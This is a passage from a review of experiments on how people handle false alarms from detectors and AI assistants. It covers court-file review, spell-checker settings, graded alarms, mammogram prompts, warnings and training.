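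### Fewer false alarms in court files

One experiment measured both kinds of error in people's final decisions, and assisted reviewers did better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responds. The court can then rule for the creditor only if the creditor's documents meet certain legal requirements, such as proof of when the debtor last made a payment. The files average about 55 pages.

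The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and cited passages from the file. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster.

The published rates for the seven requirements make it possible to estimate the number of errors in each group's 1,428 decisions, which included 89 real defects:

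| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected | 145 | 77 |
| Defects missed | 22 | 14 |
| Total errors | 167 | 91 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 32% | 49% |
| Share of defects found | 75% | 84% |

About nine-tenths of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections. The increase in defects found was less certain, because most of it came from one requirement and only one or two cases. But there is no sign that students avoided false alarms by overlooking more defects.

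Most of the false alarms that disappeared were probably the students' own. Without help, a student who couldn't find proof of a payment date in 55 pages might conclude that the proof was missing. The assistant could show her where it was. The study is therefore clear evidence that an aid can reduce total errors, but less direct evidence that people can reject a detector's false flags.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On its own, the assistant would have made roughly 100 errors on the same decisions, slightly more than the students who used it. Those students still accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

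The time limit does not explain the drop in false alarms. After ten minutes, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. The unaided students were slower, so this rule probably prevented some of their false alarms and added to their missed defects.

The assistant's design may have made its mistakes easy to spot. It first extracted quotations from the file, and the software discarded any that it could not find in the original documents. The model then wrote its recommendation. In one example, it gave 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment and cited a sentence on page 2 of the complaint. A student could check the date by opening that page, where the sentence was highlighted, without having to judge a long argument.

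Citations work less well for claims that something is missing, as the criticism of the air-quality paper showed. A student can confirm that a document contains a date by reading the cited page, but has to check the whole document to confirm that it doesn't. "Satisfied" should therefore be easier to check than "Not Satisfied".

The experiment tested the assistant as a whole, so it can't show how much the citations contributed. Irons and colleagues found that people who saw passages from the source accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who saw explanations, but also rejected more right ones, so access to the source may work partly by making people warier.

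The students also had more time than the court attorneys who do this work. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, less than half the time the students had, so attorneys might open fewer of the cited pages.

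## Ways to help users reject false alarms

Citations let a user check a flag against its source, but a user with hundreds of flags has no time to check them all. Other remedies that take less time may reduce the number of false flags she sees or raise d′, her ability to tell true flags from false ones. A remedy that only makes her criterion for accepting flags stricter is less useful, because she also rejects more true flags.

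### Fitting the threshold to the user

Raising the alerting threshold removes false flags before users have to judge them, but it also removes some true flags. In the spell-checker experiment, the better editors made 30% fewer errors on easy passages with the sensitive setting than with the specific one, while the weaker editors did slightly better with the specific setting. Giving different people different settings might therefore reduce errors. Gadala and colleagues had not tailored either setting to these users, so they expect that tailored settings could reduce errors further.

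The right setting is hard to work out by reasoning alone. Gadala and colleagues illustrate this with a collision alarm for drivers. Novices often miss signs of danger, which is a reason to give them the sensitive setting and spare experts the extra false alarms. But novices may also brake suddenly at a false alarm that an expert would ignore, so there is also a case for giving the sensitive setting to experts instead. Wet roads could change which choice is better, because sudden braking becomes more dangerous and even experts see less.

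Users do not seem to know which setting suits them. After the experiment, 35 participants said which of the two checkers they preferred. They were not significantly more likely to choose the one they had made fewer errors with (p = .23). A split of about 21 to 14 in either direction would give that p-value, so a modest ability to choose well could easily have gone undetected. But choices were no better among stronger spellers or among people for whom the setting made a large difference.

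Among the 38 people with a preference in Gadala's thesis, 67% of the better spellers (10 of 15) preferred the sensitive setting, while 61% of the weaker spellers (14 of 23) preferred the specific setting. Gadala had expected this, reasoning that better spellers would appreciate flags on difficult errors, while weaker spellers might not recognise those errors even when flagged. With so few people, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

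Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that people chose well. Most weaker spellers preferred the less sensitive setting, but as a group they made slightly fewer errors with the sensitive one, on both easy and difficult text.

Earlier studies cited by Gadala and colleagues also give little reason to let users set the threshold. Botzer and colleagues found that people generally moved it in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Lehto and colleagues found that people moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Lawrence and colleagues found that people liked being able to adjust a detector, but made less accurate decisions overall than people who couldn't adjust theirs.

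Gadala and colleagues recommend that suppliers and employers test each detector on its users and use the results to set its threshold. A detector could also adjust its own threshold, as in the alarm Meyer and Sheridan suggest for newborn intensive care, which would change its threshold as the baby gains weight. In the spell-checker experiment, everyone used both settings and the researchers worked out afterwards who had benefited, so it did not test any such policy. A direct test would choose each person's setting from one set of texts and count errors on another.

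### Graded alarms

Most detectors estimate how likely an item is to be wrong, then show the user only a flag or no flag. A graded alarm shows more of that estimate, for example with a red flag for a probable error and a yellow flag for a possible one.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes an experiment in which 44 students supervised a simulated chemical plant. An automated system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each flagged one. They could not inspect the containers and had to do arithmetic for another task at the same time. Repairing a good container and ignoring a faulty one carried the same penalty.

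Every version of the system flagged 68 containers, about 29 of which were faulty. The first version showed all the flags in red, the second split them into red and yellow, and the third split them into red, amber and yellow. Counting the green "normal" signal, the versions had two, three and four levels. The table shows how many flags of each colour the students acted on, with that colour's precision in brackets. The last three rows are estimates calculated from these counts.

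| | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags acted on | 38 of 68 (43%) | 16 of 16 (88%) | 16 of 16 (88%) |
| Amber flags acted on | – | – | 12 of 18 (50%) |
| Yellow flags acted on | – | 12 of 52 (29%) | 1 of 34 (18%) |
| Flagged faults left unrepaired | 13 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Good containers repaired | 22 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Total errors on flagged containers | 35 | 22 | 18 |

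The students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer again with four. The improvement came mainly from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faults they missed did not differ significantly between the systems, but with only about 15 students in each group, a modest reduction could have gone undetected.

Grading the flags raised the students' d′ from zero to about 1.3. When every flag was red, they could not tell true flags from false ones. With four levels, they accepted about 70% of the true flags and 23% of the false ones. They did better because the colours gave them information that the two-level system had computed but not shown, not because they had become better at judging containers.

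The advantage of four levels over three may have a simpler explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students with four levels ignored nearly all the yellow flags, as if they were green, so they may in effect have been using a two-level alarm with a higher threshold. In support of this, a plain alarm that flagged only the red and amber containers would have raised 34 flags, 23 of them true. A user who accepted them all would have repaired 11 good containers and left 6 of the original 29 flagged faults unrepaired, making 17 errors in total. That is about as good as the four-level result and needs no extra colours.

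Ignoring the weakest (yellow) flags makes sense only if a missed fault is about as bad as an unnecessary repair. If 18% of yellow flags mark real faults, acting on one is worthwhile once a missed fault is about five times as harmful as an unnecessary repair. A designer who adds a yellow level to avoid missing rare disasters may find that users take it to mean they don't need to act.

It is unclear how much grading would help someone who can examine the flagged item. A writer may already know from reading a word that its yellow flag is false, so the colour would matter mainly for words she is unsure of.

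### Showing prompts only on request

Users cannot accept a false flag they never see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared prompts that appeared automatically with prompts that people had to request. The participants were students briefly trained to find cancers that the experimenter had pasted onto healthy mammograms. Each student viewed 1,000 images in each condition, 10% of which contained a cancer. Only about one in five prompts marked a cancer.

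In the request condition, participants first judged the image alone and could then ask to see it again with any prompt. They did so on 34% of trials, and were not significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. Results for 19 participants were:

| | Automatic prompts | Prompts on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| Healthy images judged to contain a cancer | 30% | 17% |

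If these rates applied evenly across the 1,000 images, participants would have made about 296 errors with automatic prompts and 185 with prompts on request. They would have avoided about 20 false alarms for each additional cancer they missed. In real screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, the same rates would give more than 200 avoided false alarms per additional missed cancer. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much harm an unnecessary recall does.

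Participants did not get better at rejecting the prompts they saw. Overall d′ was the same in both conditions (p = .98), and when participants requested a prompt and it was false, they made more false alarms than in the automatic condition, perhaps because they asked mostly about images that already worried them. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing fewer prompts. Similarly, Kokje and colleagues found that participants did best against wrong AI answers when they had not asked for them.

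The effect on the criterion is unclear. The percentages suggest that participants were more reluctant to report a cancer when prompts were optional, but Kunar's calculation of the criterion suggests the opposite. Kunar also had to exclude 14% of the responses as too fast or too slow, and some participants were evidently hurrying through the images.

In a second experiment, 20 students always saw the prompts, but only after they had judged the image without them. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the prompts appeared immediately, and made about as many false alarms (p = .48). The delay helped when the image contained a cancer but the prompt marked the wrong place. When the prompt was correct, however, participants missed 11% of the cancers with the delay and 6% without it, perhaps because they were unwilling to give up their first answer.

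Kunar recommends this arrangement for clinics because it reduced missed cancers overall. It did not help people reject false prompts on healthy images.

### Warning users that the detector makes mistakes

A short warning takes little effort to add, but its effect depends on how strong it is. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), students again looked for cancers in mammograms with the help of red boxes. Each of the three experiments had 40 participants. Half read a message about the benefits of the boxes, and half read one about the drawbacks.

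In the first experiment, one group received a mild warning that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This group made about as many false alarms (p = .71) and missed about as many cancers as the group that had read about the benefits. Gadala's participants had also received a mild warning about the spell checker, and still changed correct words.

The second experiment used a much stronger warning. It told one group that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them, while the other group was told that the boxes were accurate and to use them. The third experiment repeated this with cancers in 10% of the images instead of 50%.

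| Effect of the strong warning | Cancers in 50% of images | Cancers in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on healthy images with a false box | Fewer (p = .03) | Fewer (p = .005) |
| Cancers missed when the box was in the wrong place | Fewer (p = .04) | No significant change |
| Cancers missed when the box was correct | No significant change | No significant change |
| Overall d′ | Higher (p = .04) | Higher (p = .01) |
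| Overall criterion | No significant change | Stricter (p = .02) |

People given the strong warning rejected more false boxes without clearly losing the benefit of the true ones, so the warning did more than make them suspicious of everything. The only reason to accept a false box is trust in the detector, but a true box draws attention to a real mass that participants can then recognise for themselves. Participants who have learned to distrust the detector may therefore lose little when it is right.

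But the comparison may overstate the warning's effect. Neither experiment had a group with neutral instructions, and the researchers told the other group to trust the boxes, so part of the difference could come from that instruction. Telling people to ignore a detector also makes little sense if the detector is useful. The advice suited the third experiment, where about four boxes in five were wrong, better than the second, where more than half were right. The warned participants still made more false alarms when there was a false box than when there was none. Kunar and Watson conclude that people cannot entirely ignore such a conspicuous mark, even when told to.

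#### Disclosing the false-alarm rate

A more precise warning tells users how often the detector raises false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. A simulated detector marked suspected mines at two settings. It was right on 83% of images at both, but made different mistakes:

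| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines missed | 11 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| False alarms on images without a mine | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Precision of its flags | 87% | 79% |

All participants used both settings, but only half knew which one was in use and how many false alarms to expect. Those who did not know were more willing to report a mine at the high setting, where their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. They seem to have followed the detector, although mines were no more common at that setting. The informed participants' criterion stayed about the same (1.12 and 1.09).

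Telling participants about the detector's false alarms did not improve their sensitivity (d′). Knowing that the detector will flag 24% of empty images does not help a user recognise which flags are false. The informed participants also trusted the detector more, so disclosing false alarms need not drive users away.

The criterion values are all well above zero, which means that participants rarely reported a mine where there was none. Disclosing the false-alarm rate could therefore prevent few false alarms. Knocton and colleagues suggest that telling users the precision of the flags might be more useful than telling them the false-alarm rate. Precision is closer to what a user needs because it is the chance that a given flag is correct.

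#### Changing the wording of a prompt

The wording of each prompt can also show that the detector is uncertain. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the red boxes with a written message beside the mammogram. Across four experiments, 152 students saw either "Cancer Present" or the less certain "Cancer Likely". In two experiments, only suspect images had a message. In the other two, images the detector classified as healthy also had one, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

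Neither the wording of the message (p = .69) nor showing a message on every image (p = .96) significantly affected false alarms. Students made more false alarms when a message wrongly indicated a cancer, however it was phrased. These messages marked no place on the image, so the eye-catching red boxes are not the only reason people accept false prompts.

Students missed the fewest cancers when the definite message appeared only on suspect images. This was partly because a message on every image made them more likely to miss a cancer that the detector had also missed, since an explicit "absent" seems to reassure people more than no message does.

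The less certain wording may even do harm. In the experiment where "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspect images, students missed more cancers when the message was correct than when there was no message. Patterson and Kunar cannot explain this, and it did not happen in the other experiment with the same wording. The wording was the same on every flag, so unlike the colours of a graded alarm, it could not help students tell a strong prompt from a weak one.

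### Training and feedback

Training could in principle raise d′ by teaching users what false flags look like, but the few controlled comparisons do not all favour it. In the 2026 cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who had learned more about how the AI assistant worked wrote worse letters. A user can understand how a tool works in general without knowing whether a particular sentence is wrong, and that understanding may make the tool seem more trustworthy. Asking users for a written reason worked better in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, but it changes the task at every decision rather than training users for later ones.

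Practice on realistic examples looks more promising. In the security experiment by Dutt and colleagues, two groups trained on different sets of alarms and then took the same test. The group whose training set had more real alarms judged both real and false ones better, so it made fewer errors in total. Its training set also had more real alarms than the test did, which suggests that training should not simply copy the low rate of real problems at work.

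The sonar experiment also shows how much practice can matter. Participants' accuracy without the detector rose from 70% in their first block of images to 84% in their second, although they received no feedback. With the detector, they scored 81% and 82%, about the same as the detector alone. Participants who could recognise a mine themselves needed the detector less, but the experiment did not compare practised and unpractised people on the same false flags.

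Feedback has a less certain effect. Wiczorek and Meyer's participants received feedback but still relied on an alarm that performed worse than they did, and feedback made Fysh and Bindemann's participants depend more on advice that was usually correct. In both cases, users could learn how often the detector was right without learning which of its flags were false. Learning how often it is right changes how readily users report an error (their criterion) but does little to help them tell real errors from false alarms (d′).

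Users may also fail to act on what they have learned. Before the main task in the graded-alarm experiment, the students judged 100 practice containers, heard a sound after every wrong decision, and then learned the true precision of each colour. Students who saw only red flags still acted on 56% of the flags. If they had ignored every flag, they would have made about 29 errors instead of 35. Everyone received the same practice, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

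Kunar proposes that mammogram readers take courses on cognitive biases and on how people overlook rare targets, but Kunar's experiments did not test such courses. Gadala and colleagues suggest that frequent feedback might help users choose a better threshold, but say the evidence is inconclusive.

### How the remedies compare

The table compares each remedy with the alternative tested in the same experiment, so effect sizes are not comparable across rows. "Items spoiled" includes any correct item that users treated as wrong, such as a healthy mammogram they judged to show cancer.

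| Remedy | What it changed | Errors found | Items spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting for better editors, on easy text | Number of flags | Not reported for this group | Not reported for this group | 30% fewer |
| Letting users set the threshold (Lawrence and colleagues) | Number of flags | Not reported | Not reported | More |
| Four alarm levels instead of two | d′ | No significant change | Fewer | About half as many (estimate) |
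| Prompts on request | Number of prompts seen | Fewer | Fewer | Probably fewer (estimate) |
| Prompts after a first look | Unclear | More | No significant change | Not reported |
| Mild warning | Nothing detectable | No significant change | No significant change | Not reported |
| Strong warning | d′, and the criterion in one experiment | More in one experiment, when the box was misplaced | Fewer when the box was false | Not reported |
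| Disclosing the false-alarm rate | Criterion | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| "Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely" | d′, slightly | No significant change overall | No significant change | Not reported |
| Explaining how a writing assistant works | Not measured | Not measured | More grammatical errors | Not measured |
| Practice with more real alarms (Dutt and colleagues) | d′ | More | Fewer | Fewer |
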